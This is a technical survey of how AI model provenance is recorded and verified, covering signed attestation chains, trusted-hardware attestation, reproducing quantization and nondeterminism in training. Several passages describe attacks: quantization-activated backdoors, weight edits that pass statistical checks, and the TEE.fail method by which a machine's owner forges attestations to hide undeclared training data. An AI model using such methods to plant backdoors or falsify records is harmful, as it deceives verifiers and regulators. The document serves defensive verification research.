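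Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. The student need not contain any of the teacher's weights, so comparing weights may not reveal the connection. If the teacher is available only through a commercial service, the company can record the model's advertised name, the dates and the digests of its outputs, but the provider could change the model without changing the name. Sharif proposes that providers sign each output together with digests of the prompt and the weights. These signatures would be ideal for a distillation record, but Sharif wrote in a March 2026 draft that no production system provides them.

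Merging is simpler because it is ordinary arithmetic. Two models can be averaged with weights such as 0.7 and 0.3. For a LoRA adapter, the calculation for each affected matrix W is

W′ = W + sBA

where B and A are the adapter's two thin matrices and s is a scaling factor. If W is 8,192 by 8,192 and the adapter has rank 16, B and A together contain 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. Rounding to 16 bits before the addition instead of after it can change many of the results slightly, which is why the record needs the precision. With that and the value of s, a verifier can repeat the merge.

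### How Atlas builds the chain

Atlas, the Intel Labs prototype designed by Spoczynski and colleagues, hashes a job's inputs and outputs and signs the results inside a TEE based on Intel TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. It links the resulting records, called "transformation attestations", by including in each one the digest of the earlier attestation for every input that passed verification. During training, the client program that runs alongside the job also tracks changes to the weights, hyperparameters and configuration.

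The client follows the job through Kubeflow's standard interfaces, so the researchers did not have to change their test pipelines much. It writes each attestation as a C2PA manifest, and the modified Sigstore log checks the manifest's signature and measurements before accepting it. The design also allows a separate Merkle tree for each pipeline, with the root of one pipeline's tree embedded in the next. A verifier can then trace a model across pipelines with less searching.

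When a later job takes a model as input, a verification service checks the signatures and compares the model's digest with the expected value. It then checks the hardware evidence that the recorded steps ran as expected. Finally, it follows the links back as far as the verifier's policy requires. The service saves its results and checks independent items in parallel, which reduced verification time by up to half in preliminary tests.

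Spoczynski and colleagues tried Atlas on two fine-tuning pipelines. One adapted a version of BERT, an early language model, and covered the work from the pretrained model to deployment. The other fine-tuned a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance, using base models of about two billion parameters. In the BERT pipeline, Atlas added under 8% overhead to training, most of it from generating manifests. Verification time grew in proportion to model size.

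Those results are encouraging for small models but preliminary. The researchers give only an upper limit for the overhead. The prototype's hardware protection covers the CPU side, while large models are trained mostly on GPUs. The researchers leave coordinating TEEs across many machines for future work. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware and side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from signals such as timing.

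The prototype also runs its verification service inside the helper program that writes the manifests. An attacker who took over that program might be able to both write and approve a false record, so a real deployment should separate verification from manifest writing. Spoczynski and colleagues argue that Atlas can expose undeclared dependencies, but they report no attack tests, and the client may miss data that reaches a job through an unmonitored route.

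### Repeating a conversion

Format conversion and quantization are the easiest links to check, because a verifier can repeat them instead of trusting the signer. Even at a thousand operations per weight, quantizing a model with 70 billion weights takes 7 × 10¹³ operations. Pretraining it on fifteen trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴, roughly 90 billion times as many.

To check the company's 4-bit file, a verifier downloads the merged model and confirms that its digest is e882. The verifier then runs the recorded version of the converter and compares the output's digest with 6a41, and runs the quantizer with the recorded settings and compares that output's digest with 94cb. The three files total about 315 GB, which one processor core can hash in a little over five minutes at 1 GB per second. llama.cpp quantizes on the CPU, so the verifier doesn't need a GPU.

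This works only if the same inputs always give the same bytes. Quantization in the common GGUF formats divides the weights into small blocks and stores a 4-bit code for each weight, with shared scaling factors for each block. The program tries different scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. It can also use an importance matrix, a calibration file that gives some weights' errors more influence. Some processors combine a multiplication and an addition into one operation, rounding once instead of twice. This tiny difference can lead the program to choose another scale and store different codes.

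Liu and Tsai quantized the same model on an Arm machine and an x86 machine. With the default builds, three of the four formats tested produced different bytes on the two machines. Turning off the combined operation at compile time made the output identical for all four. This had no measurable effect on quality in their test, where perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.750 with the operation off and 10.744 by default. As of September 2026, llama.cpp did not turn the operation off by default.

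Publishers rarely provide enough information for a verifier to repeat their work. In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face. None recorded the environment used to build the quantizer, and only 19 model cards named the llama.cpp release.

Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce eight files from four of the repositories, which disclosed more than most. Using only the information on the model cards, they matched one file. For the newer models, the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision without noting this on the cards. Once Liu and Tsai took each tensor's format from the published file and used a suitable compiler setting, seven of the eight matched on x86 and five on Arm. The file that failed on both came from an older release whose output also depended on the instruction set of the machine that compiled it. Two more failed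 on Arm because x86 and Arm machines encode blocks of zeros differently, which does not affect the model.

The publisher also has to supply the importance matrix itself, and the record has to include its digest, not just the calibration text. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a matrix from the same text, none of its 186 entries matched the original exactly. The typical difference was only about 0.006%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

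Format conversion caused less trouble. Liu and Tsai checked one case and reproduced the publisher's 16-bit GGUF file exactly from the original model. A newer converter produced the same weights but different metadata. The quantizer can also write the calibration file's local path into its output, which changes the digest of the whole file. Publishing separate digests for the tensors and the metadata would keep these harmless differences from looking like tampering.

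### Close matches and partial checks

Accepting a close match when the bytes differ is risky. Sharif's draft recommends limits on the error in each layer, but Liu and Tsai found that, across different build environments, up to about two million small, randomly placed edits to a 1.5-billion-parameter model could pass as honest variation. A targeted attack could succeed within a much tighter tolerance. By slightly changing the weights for a single word, they made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the change passed all three of their statistical tests, although a check for an exact match would have caught it.

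Checking a random sample of the file is also weak against small changes. The 70-billion-parameter model has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker alters 1,000 of them, a verifier who samples 0.3% of the blocks has a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker alters only ten, the verifier has to sample 26% for the same chance, and repeating the whole conversion is simpler.

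An exact match shows that the stated source and settings produce the quantized file, but the source may be malicious. Attackers can prepare a 16-bit model that behaves normally until someone quantizes it, and Sharif's draft cites a success rate of 88.7% for such an attack. Running the stated conversion correctly would still reproduce the attack, so safety tests should use the quantized file, and the test records should list that file's digest.

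Exact repetition may also be impossible for methods that quantize on GPUs, such as GPTQ and AWQ. Liu and Tsai suggest relying on hardware attestation for those.

### Where the chain breaks

The chain most often breaks at the start. If the base publisher released only a signed file, the support company's chain ends at 3b9e. The company's own records are still useful, and CoSAI recommends keeping whatever verification remains possible when earlier records are missing. The company should mark the gap, because the chain can otherwise look complete.

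A third-party conversion leaves a gap in the chain of records if nobody documents it. If a volunteer had made the 4-bit file without a record, the company could try to reproduce it by guessing the settings, but it would usually be easier to discard the file and make a new one from the signed original.

Nobody can repeat a conversion without its parent model. Of the 198 repositories that Liu and Tsai examined, 50 lacked either retrievable full-precision weights or the calibration file. The signatures and links remain valid after a parent is deleted, and a copy from any other source can replace it if the digest matches. For a company that can afford to train the 140 GB merged model, storing it for as long as anyone uses the quantized version is a small expense.

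### Policies for a partly attested chain

A company that receives a model with an incomplete history has to decide whether to accept it. The table shows how five policies would treat the 4-bit support assistant if every step except the base model's training had a record.

| Policy | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Require a complete history | Reject | Excludes most current models |
| Check the last three steps | Accept | Never reaches the training steps |
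| Require records back to an approved base model | Accept if 3b9e is on the list | Someone has to decide which base models to approve |
| Rely on a trusted verifier's summary | Depends on the verifier | Hides the details |
| Accept and list the gaps | Accept with a warning | Users may ignore the warning |

Atlas lets a verifier choose how many steps to trace, but a fixed number is easy to exploit. For this model, tracing back three steps would cover only quantization, conversion and merging. A dishonest producer could also convert the model back and forth between formats, adding enough steps to put a suspicious one beyond the limit.

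SLSA defines a format for verification summaries, in which a verifier signs the result of checking an artifact against a policy. The verifier can check each dependency's provenance or rely on an existing summary for it. Summaries would suit a base model publisher that keeps its training records confidential but lets an auditor inspect them. The level in a summary applies only to the artifact itself, so a fine-tuned model can have Build L3 even if its base has no provenance. An optional field gives the number of dependencies at each level, but a single dependency at the lowest level could be a minor script or the entire base model.

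Requiring records back to an approved base model is probably the best policy for now. It lets companies use open models with incomplete histories while holding their own work to a stricter standard. Reproducing every conversion exactly would strengthen the policy. The rule has to apply to every parent of a merged model, though. If the German adapter came from an anonymous account and had no record, the merged model should fail, even if the rest of its history was well documented.

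## Binding a checkpoint to attested hardware

A verifier who traces a model back to an approved base model still has to trust the administrators of every platform that signed a record along the way. Trusted hardware can reduce this dependence. The processor signs a report of the software it loaded, using a key that the administrators cannot normally read, so the verifier relies on the chip's manufacturer instead.

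The job that fine-tuned the eight-billion-parameter support assistant used base model 40c7, conversations b81e and code 93fa, and produced the model manifest e19a. Suppose the company reruns the job on a rented server with eight GPUs, inside a confidential virtual machine, a TEE that isolates a whole operating system from the server's operator.

### From boot to a signed digest

The process begins with measured boot. Before each piece of software starts, the piece that loads it computes its digest and adds it to a register:

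R_new = H(R_old ∘ digest of the component)

Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component and their order. Many servers keep these registers in a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip. Intel's TDX, the technology behind many confidential virtual machines, has its own module that measures the machine's image at launch.

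The software in the virtual machine then asks the processor for a report and can include 64 bytes of its own data. The processor adds the boot measurements and an authentication code that only it can compute. A separate Intel program checks the authentication code and signs the report, which is then called a quote. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the signing key's certificate leads back to Intel, so an outsider can confirm that the quote came from a genuine processor.

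The quote covers the CPU side, but GPUs do nearly all the arithmetic in training, and each must produce its own report. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on NVIDIA's H100, because NVIDIA has published few details. The factory burns a unique secret into each GPU. At boot, the GPU mixes the secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, which it uses to sign a report containing 64 records of its firmware and settings. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, checks online that none has been revoked, and compares the measurements with the reference values NVIDIA publishes for that driver and firmware. The GPU and the virtual machine also agree on session keys and encrypt the data that passes between them.

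An attacker could save valid reports, change the software and present the old reports. To prevent this, the verifier sends a fresh random number, called a nonce, and accepts only reports that contain it. But a customer who downloads the model a year later can't send a nonce to a machine that has stopped running. The company could instead use the latest root of a public transparency log as the nonce, because nobody could have known that value much earlier.

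Last, the software creates a signing key inside the virtual machine and asks for a quote that includes

H(nonce ∘ public key ∘ GPU reports)

as its own data. This ties the key to the measured software and to the eight GPUs. The private key stays in protected memory and disappears when the virtual machine stops. When training ends, the software uses it to sign one statement with the input digests 40c7, b81e and 93fa and the output digest e19a. If a fault interrupts the job, the restarted machine needs a new key and a new quote, so each segment of a long run has its own.

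### The software makes the claim

The processor signs the measurements of the loaded software and 64 bytes that it does not interpret. The training software supplies the claim that e19a came from b81e. If that software signed any digests a user typed in, the quote would be just as valid. Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview* acknowledges that its product has the same limitation, since it certifies only that particular code ran on particular data and leaves users to check the contents of both.

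A verifier therefore needs to know what the measured software does. The publisher has to release the source code and a way to rebuild the image with the same digest, and someone competent has to read the code. This is realistic for a small service that hashes files and launches one kind of job. It is much harder for a general environment that runs whatever script a researcher uploads, because the boot measurement is the same for every script. In that case, the service must also hash the script, as it does here with 93fa.

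Boot measurements can also become out of date. Schambach and colleagues point out that administrators of Kubernetes, which manages many cloud workloads, can open a root shell inside a running confidential virtual machine. The quote still shows the original software. Their system, EnclaveX, adds an operating system module that measures the training program itself, and it releases decryption keys only to a program that matches the owner's policy. For provenance, an image with no remote shell would be simpler. The image should also block internet access, as a hermetic build does.

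Similarly, a GPU's report covers its firmware and settings but not the calculations it later performs, which depend on the commands it receives. Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue's position markers unencrypted. An attacker who controls the server could use these markers to reorder, repeat or drop commands, which may partly undermine the integrity of a job. The researchers reported this to NVIDIA and recommended encrypting the markers too.

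### AICert, Laminator and PAL\*M

Several research systems connect models to hardware reports, including Atlas, whose prototype protects only the CPU side. Three others show how much the result depends on what the system measures.

*Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) presented AICert, the simplest of these systems, as a joint project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security. AICert starts a cloud machine from a known image and records measurements of the boot software, the inputs, the outputs and the server's certificate in TPM registers. The cloud provider then signs the register values. AICert doesn't need confidential GPUs because a TPM only records measurements, but it also doesn't isolate the job while it runs. The cloud operator could change the weights in memory, so Mithril Security lists the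 operator as a trusted party. AICert is therefore useful against a dishonest model builder who rents machines from an honest cloud provider.

The prototype covers only fine-tuning with public data on Microsoft's Azure cloud, and no third party had audited it when Aguirre and Millet wrote. They overstate its value when they suggest that a verifier could confirm that fine-tuning introduced no backdoors. Their own list of problems not yet addressed includes detecting poisoned data.

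*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen et al., 2024) runs the work inside an SGX enclave, an older kind of Intel TEE that isolates one program instead of a whole virtual machine. The enclave's identity is a digest of its initial memory, which includes digests of the files the program treats as trusted. The program can attest to the training procedure and to properties such as a model's accuracy, its fairness, or the share of women in a dataset. A regulator can then learn that a private dataset meets a requirement without seeing the data.

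Laminator combines these attestations with certificates from outside parties. A hospital might certify that a dataset with a certain digest contains its patients' records. One attestation could show that a model was trained on that dataset, and another that the model scored 91% on a particular test. The verifier links the certificate and the two attestations by matching digests. The hardware doesn't check the hospital's claim, so the verifier has to trust the hospital as well as Intel.

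Laminator works on CPUs with fairly small classifiers. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to language models by combining a TDX virtual machine with a confidential H100. Large datasets posed a problem because the files stay on an ordinary disk and the job reads records in random order. The server's operator could therefore swap a record after the software has hashed the dataset but before the job reads it.

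PAL\*M hashes each record as it is read and combines the results with a multiset hash, whose value does not depend on the order of the items. The software turns each record into a large number and multiplies the numbers together modulo a 2048-bit prime. For example, if three records become 3, 5 and 7 and the modulus is 11, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in any order. Replacing the 7 with a 4 changes the product to 60 and the remainder to 5. PAL\*M also attaches each record's position in the dataset before hashing it, so the operator can't answer a request for record 20 with record 900.

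The multiset hash does not fix the order in which the job read the records. The code and the seed have to determine that order, so the statement has to cover both. The hash also can't be compared directly with the Merkle root in a data manifest. PAL\*M can produce a further attestation that an ordinary digest and a multiset hash came from the same dataset, and a similar attestation could link the hash to the root b81e.

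| | AICert | Laminator | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | TPM | Intel SGX | Intel TDX and one NVIDIA H100 |
| What it measures | Boot software, inputs and outputs | Enclave program, inputs and outputs | Virtual machine, GPU state, inputs, outputs and each record read |
| Who must be trusted | Cloud provider and Mithril Security's software | Intel, the enclave program and outside certifiers | Intel, NVIDIA and the measured software |
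| Tested or intended use | Fine-tuning | Classifiers on CPUs | Language models of up to eight billion parameters |
| Reported extra cost | None given | Negligible if the job already runs in a TEE | About 6% or less for training and fine-tuning |

The overhead figures for PAL\*M also use a job already running in a TEE as the baseline. Training GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, took about 401 minutes. Measurement added seconds when the dataset fitted in protected memory and 24 minutes when the job read it from disk. Fine-tuning models with about four to eight billion parameters took at most about 2% longer. Preparing a dataset took 60% longer because each record needs little other work, but a trainer can do this once and reuse the result. Producing the hardware reports took about one second.

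Hashing each record took about 2.4 milliseconds, almost regardless of the task. At that rate, one processor core would take 51 days to hash the 1.8 billion sequences of the fifteen-trillion-token corpus, and a thousand cores would take a little over an hour. That would be a small amount of compute for a run of that size.

Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols. They confirmed that an attacker who controls the server's software and network cannot forge or replay the evidence, provided the hardware keeps its keys secret.

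### The cost of protected training

Protection slows training mainly because GPUs have to encrypt what they send each other. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies the common arrangement in which every GPU holds a full copy of the model and processes different data. After each step, the GPUs add up their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs, each GPU performs 4(n − 1) encryptions and decryptions per exchange. GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, splits its gradients into 142 exchanges, so with four GPUs, each GPU performs 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 encryptions and decryptions per step.

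On four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. These figures overstate the slowdown on current hardware. NVIDIA had not released drivers for confidential training on several GPUs, so the researchers emulated the protection with their own encryption programs. They also trained GPT-2-XL on one example per GPU at a time, which left little computation to offset the communication. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger pieces reduced GPT-2-XL's slowdown to a factor of about three.

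Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much the real protection slows jobs on a server with eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA GPU. They ran each job with and without protection on the same machine. A dense model with 41 billion parameters took 13% longer per step in bf16, a common 16-bit number format. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, took 11% longer. Encrypting traffic between GPUs accounted for the whole difference.

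In FP8, an 8-bit format, the dense model took 24% longer. Asad and Grunseid leave this result out of their headline range of 10 to 13% and recommend bf16 instead. That seems fair for their setup, in which FP8 was slightly slower than bf16 even without protection. A laboratory that has tuned its training to run faster in FP8 might lose more, because faster computation makes communication a larger share of each step.

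| Source | Set-up | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, emulated protection, average of six models | 8.68 times as long |
| Lee and colleagues | The same, GPT-2-XL with larger transfers | 3.03 times as long |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, 41B dense model, bf16 | 13% |
| Asad and Grunseid | The same, FP8 | 24% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s, mixture-of-experts model with about 43B parameters | 11% |

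Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing company, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead. Their method is sound, but they trained in-house models that outsiders cannot test, and they did not measure the time for attestation or for starting the virtual machines. At 13% overhead, a 60-day run would take about eight days longer. Hashing every record, as PAL\*M does, could add several more days.

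Many laboratories still use GPUs with no such protection. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) let ordinary GPUs calculate the gradients while a TEE on the CPU keeps the model and recalculates a random sample of the GPUs' work. This added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time, whereas training entirely inside the CPU's TEE was 8.0 to 9.2 times slower. They aim to show that a trainer applied differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single person's record has much influence on the model.

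Their checks catch frequent cheating but may miss a trainer who cheats in fewer than 50 steps. In the attacks they tried, cheating in so few steps gained the trainer little. This may not hold for provenance in general, because someone might need to alter only a few steps to plant a backdoor.

### Runs across many machines

The B200 measurements cover only one server, while the largest runs use thousands. In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read a GPU's memory directly, a technique called GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. Data has to go from the GPU to its own CPU, across the network to the other machine's CPU, and then to the other GPU. For each GPU, the CPU encrypts and decrypts traffic on about one core, at roughly 10 GB per second.

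A 70-billion-parameter model might be trained on 1,024 GPUs, eight to a machine, with each GPU in a machine holding an eighth of the gradients, or 17.5 GB at 16 bits per value. To add up the gradients across machines in a ring, each GPU sends about twice that, or 35 GB, and receives as much. This could take 0.7 seconds over a direct connection at 400 gigabits per second, but takes at least 3.5 seconds at 10 GB per second. The calculations for a batch of four million tokens take about 3.3 seconds if each GPU performs 500 trillion operations per second, so communication at the slower rate could double the length of a step unless engineers overlap the two. None of the studies above reports a measurement at this scale, and 13% is probably too low an estimate for a large cluster.

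The older H100 generation has further restrictions. According to NVIDIA's release notes, its multi-GPU mode works only on air-cooled servers with eight GPUs, and only when one virtual machine uses all eight.

The amount of evidence also grows with the number of machines. A run on 16,000 GPUs, the size of Llama 3 405B's, would need about 2,000 quotes and 16,000 GPU reports, and a new set after any restart that reboots the machines. The machines also have to check one another before they exchange gradients, since a single unprotected machine could feed in updates from undeclared data. PAL\*M's multiset hash suits distributed training because multiplying the hashes from all the machines gives the hash of the whole dataset. But PAL\*M leaves distributed training, including the problem of corrupted machines, to future work.

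### When the trainer owns the machine

Companies developed confidential computing mainly to protect customers from cloud operators. When a regulator doubts a laboratory's account of its own training run, the laboratory is often the operator, with root access and staff who can open the server and attach equipment to it.

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues described in *TEE.fail* a device they had built to record the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It cost under $1,000 in second-hand parts, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a setup at about $170,000. Server processors from Intel and AMD encrypt this traffic deterministically, so writing the same value to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. By matching repeated ciphertexts while an Intel program was signing, the researchers recovered the key that certifies a machine's attestation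 keys. With it, they could sign a report for any software they liked, and verifiers would accept it as coming from a genuine, fully updated processor.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attacker also needs control of the operating system, and that the attack then takes about three minutes. An outsider would struggle to get that control, but the owner already has it.

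NVIDIA's scheme relies on the confidential virtual machine to pass on accurate evidence about its GPUs, but a forged virtual machine can pass on whatever evidence an attacker chooses. The researchers presented another computer's GPU attestation as their own and ran the work with no protection, without having to break into a GPU.

They also extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's newest server processors. This result may matter even more for training records, because the key that signs the input and output digests is held in the same kind of memory. An owner could copy the training software's key without extracting the processor's attestation key.

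A dishonest company with its own servers could train the support assistant on version 3 of the conversations, which includes customers who withdrew consent. It would then sign a statement listing b81e, the digest of version 4, as the input and the new model's digest as the output. The quote would show the approved software, the borrowed GPU reports would contain the right nonce, and every check described so far would pass.

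Two earlier, related attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, targeted machines with DDR4, an older type of memory. The equipment cost under $50 for Battering RAM and about $1,000 for WireTap, according to The Hacker News (2025). TEE.fail extended the approach to DDR5, which the latest servers use.

The manufacturers did not dispute the findings. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Schneier objects that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to protect against.

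Intel published this limit in 2021, but many people who build on the technology still overlook it. Schambach and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both assume protection against an attacker who can probe a server's memory, while Chantasantitam and colleagues explicitly exclude devices on the memory bus. Regardless of what enclaves were meant for, a regulator can hardly treat a quote as strong evidence against a machine's owner when the manufacturer does not claim that it withstands tampering by the owner. The quote is still useful against remote intruders, and against employees who have passwords but no access to the machine room.

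### Proposed remedies

No software update will fix the vulnerability in existing processors. Intel told Chuang and colleagues, according to their 2026 poster, that it cannot change the memory encryption of current CPUs through microcode, the updatable instructions inside a processor. They expect the attack to remain practical for the foreseeable future. Intel (2025) offers an integrity mode on recent Xeon processors and recommends it as a defense against attacks like Battering RAM, which redirect memory addresses, but the mode does not stop a device that only reads memory. Intel's early enclaves used stronger encryption but protected at most 512 MB of memory. Chuang and colleagues call for research into a version that works for the terabyte of memory that servers need.

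One partial remedy is to bind each GPU's report to one virtual machine. Intel's documentation for its attestation service describes collecting evidence from the CPU and the GPU independently and sending the GPU's part to NVIDIA for checking. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the nonce among the fields of the result, but a nonce shows only that a report is recent, and an attacker can forward the nonce to someone else's GPU. If the GPU also signed the public key of the virtual machine it was serving, a report obtained this way would contain the wrong key and the attack would fail. An owner could still connect a genuine GPU to a forged virtual machine, because the GPU would sign whatever key that machine supplied.

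TDISP, a standard for connecting devices to confidential virtual machines, would strengthen the same link. It lets a virtual machine directly control a GPU or network card, and it encrypts all data passing between them and protects its integrity. Asad and Grunseid expect this to restore direct transfers between GPUs and the network, which would remove much of the overhead of training across machines, but support was not yet available for the hardware they tested in 2026. TDISP also does not change the processor's memory encryption, so it would not prevent TEE.fail.

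The remaining option is to control who can touch the machines. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects used to accept any computer with a valid quote, but are now adding checks that the processor is in a known data centre, or accepting only listed processors. Intel supports this approach and notes that owners can use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, argues for a separate, verifiable statement of hardware custody alongside the software measurements.

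If a company rents its servers, the cloud provider could make that statement. The provider then becomes a trusted party, as in AICert, but it has to be honest only about where the machine is and who has had access to it. This works less well for a laboratory that owns its data centres, or for a cloud company that trains its own models, because the statement would come from the party under suspicion. In those cases, an outside inspector would have to seal the servers before they first start and keep them sealed throughout the run. A single visit would not be enough, because an owner can extract a key, remove the device and go on using the key.

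## Why repeated training runs give different weights

A machine's owner may be able to forge its signed records, so a suspicious verifier would rather repeat the work than trust them. A verifier can check most software by rebuilding it and comparing digests, but this usually fails for training, even when everyone is honest, mainly because computers round the results of arithmetic.

### Rounding and the order of addition

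A 32-bit floating-point number holds 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. Near 100,000,000, the numbers it can represent are 8 apart. Adding from left to right gives

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

but adding the last two terms first gives

100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0

because −99,999,999 is not representable and rounds to −100,000,000.

Training consists largely of long sums. Each entry in a matrix product adds up thousands of terms, and each gradient adds up contributions from every token in the batch. A GPU splits each sum among many threads and then combines their partial results, so the total depends on how the GPU divides the work and the order in which it combines the results.

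The order of additions can vary even on one machine. In an atomic addition, each group of threads adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes, so small differences in timing change the order. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem to the backward pass of attention, which calculates gradients for the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another.

The kernel, the GPU program that does the adding, can also change between runs. GPU libraries contain several kernels for the same operation, and different kernels add in different orders. Some software times a few of them and keeps the fastest, as Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *CertiSum*.

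Different GPU models have different numbers of cores and sizes of cache, so they divide the work differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further differences between processors. Some round once when they multiply and add, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Random numbers can also differ. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024), five GPU models given the same seed produced identical random numbers for requests of up to 40,960 values, but at 40,961 the numbers from one older model differed from the rest.

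In large runs, communication over the network is another source of variation. How the communication library combines gradients depends on the message size, the number of GPUs and the network layout. If a failure shrinks a cluster from 1,000 machines to 992, the order in which gradients are added can change for the rest of the run. An ordinary data loader may also distribute the data differently across the smaller cluster, which changes the batches.

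### How a last-digit difference grows

The optimizer can enlarge a tiny difference on the first step. Suppose the terms of one parameter's gradient nearly cancel, so that adding them in one order gives 0.0000002 and adding them in another gives −0.0000002. Adam divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its first step moves the parameter by almost the full learning rate, even with a gradient this small. At a learning rate of 0.0003, the two runs move the parameter by nearly 0.0003 in opposite directions, leaving a gap over a thousand times the difference between the gradients.

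Once the weights of two runs differ, the runs calculate different gradients, which produces further differences. If the difference grew by only 0.1% per step, it would be about 22,000 times as large after 10,000 steps. Real growth is less regular, and several groups have measured the resulting differences.

| What differed between the runs | Measured effect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPU model | Weights 1.1 apart, compared with 133.2 for a different data order | Srivastava and colleagues |
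| Number of GPUs and division of work, changed every 40 steps | Loss differs by up to 4.2% | Rhyner and colleagues |
| AMD or NVIDIA GPUs | Loss differs by about 1% at the median and up to 20% | Rhyner and colleagues |

The loss figures come from 200-step runs in MXFP4, a 4-bit number format that is especially sensitive. When Rhyner and colleagues split a model across four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many predicted tokens changed in MXFP4 as in bf16.

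Srivastava and colleagues' weight distances suggest that an honest repeat on another GPU gives a model much closer to the original than a repeat with shuffled data does. But averages can hide large local changes. *Silent Failures Beyond the 32-Bit Index Range* (2026) cites research from 2020 in which identical training runs differed by up to 2.9% in overall accuracy but up to 52.4% in accuracy on a single class.

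Reinforcement learning is harder to reproduce because the model generates its own training data. Rhyner and colleagues had an eight-billion-parameter model answer 32 questions, first one at a time on one GPU and then in batches of four spread over four GPUs. Even though the model always chose its most probable token, seven answers changed in bf16 and all 32 changed in ordinary MXFP4. Two training runs whose answers differ in this way soon learn from different text.

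### What identical bits cost

Fixing the random seeds and the data order adds the least overhead. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility* distinguishes this kind of repeatability from full bitwise determinism. To keep the data order when the number of GPUs changes, the loader has to define the sequence of batches before assigning it to GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues number every stretch of text and give number m to GPU m mod R, where R is the number of GPUs. Number 16 goes to GPU 0 in a group of four and to GPU 4 in a group of six, but it belongs to the same training step in both cases. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes another loader that keeps batches identical when the number of GPUs changes.

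The next measure is to add numbers in a fixed order instead of using atomic additions. According to Qiang and colleagues, this slows most operations only slightly, because large batches keep the GPU busy without splitting individual sums. The exception is attention. In FlashAttention-3, a widely used implementation, the deterministic backward pass can be up to 37.9% slower because groups of threads must wait their turn. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that fewer groups wait, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

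Developers may accept such costs because determinism also helps them debug. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues point out in *OpGuard* that the loss is too noisy to show where a faulty run went wrong. If two runs should match bit for bit, the first operation that differs locates the fault. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a large Chinese model, also cites debugging as a reason for using deterministic kernels throughout training, and describes the overhead as minimal.

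These methods normally require the same GPU model, software versions and division of work. They can also be awkward to configure. The instructions for a repeatable reinforcement learning run in vLLM's *Reproducibility* include uninstalling FlashAttention 3 and fixing the algorithm that combines results across GPUs. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) presents kernels that give the same bits however many GPUs share each matrix, so the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them can produce matching results. Rhyner and colleagues report an overhead of 22 to 63% for those kernels.

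Chips from different manufacturers are harder to match bit for bit, because they round intermediate results differently even when they add in the same order. Rhyner and colleagues' system, CertiSum, avoids the problem by making the sums exact. Values in MXFP4 are small multiples of a shared power of two, so their products become whole numbers after scaling. A 32-bit accumulator represents whole numbers exactly up to 2²⁴, about 16.8 million. If the magnitudes of the products in a sum total less than that, no addition needs rounding and the order doesn't matter. In tests on web text, 99.2% of matrix outputs needed no more than 24 bits. CertiSum checks an upper bound for each output and recalculates exactly any that might exceed the limit.

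With this method, an eight-billion-parameter model trained on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs had identical weights and optimizer states after 200 steps. Changing the number of AMD GPUs during a run also left the bits unchanged. But the tests used at most four GPUs, so the overhead on a large cluster is unknown.

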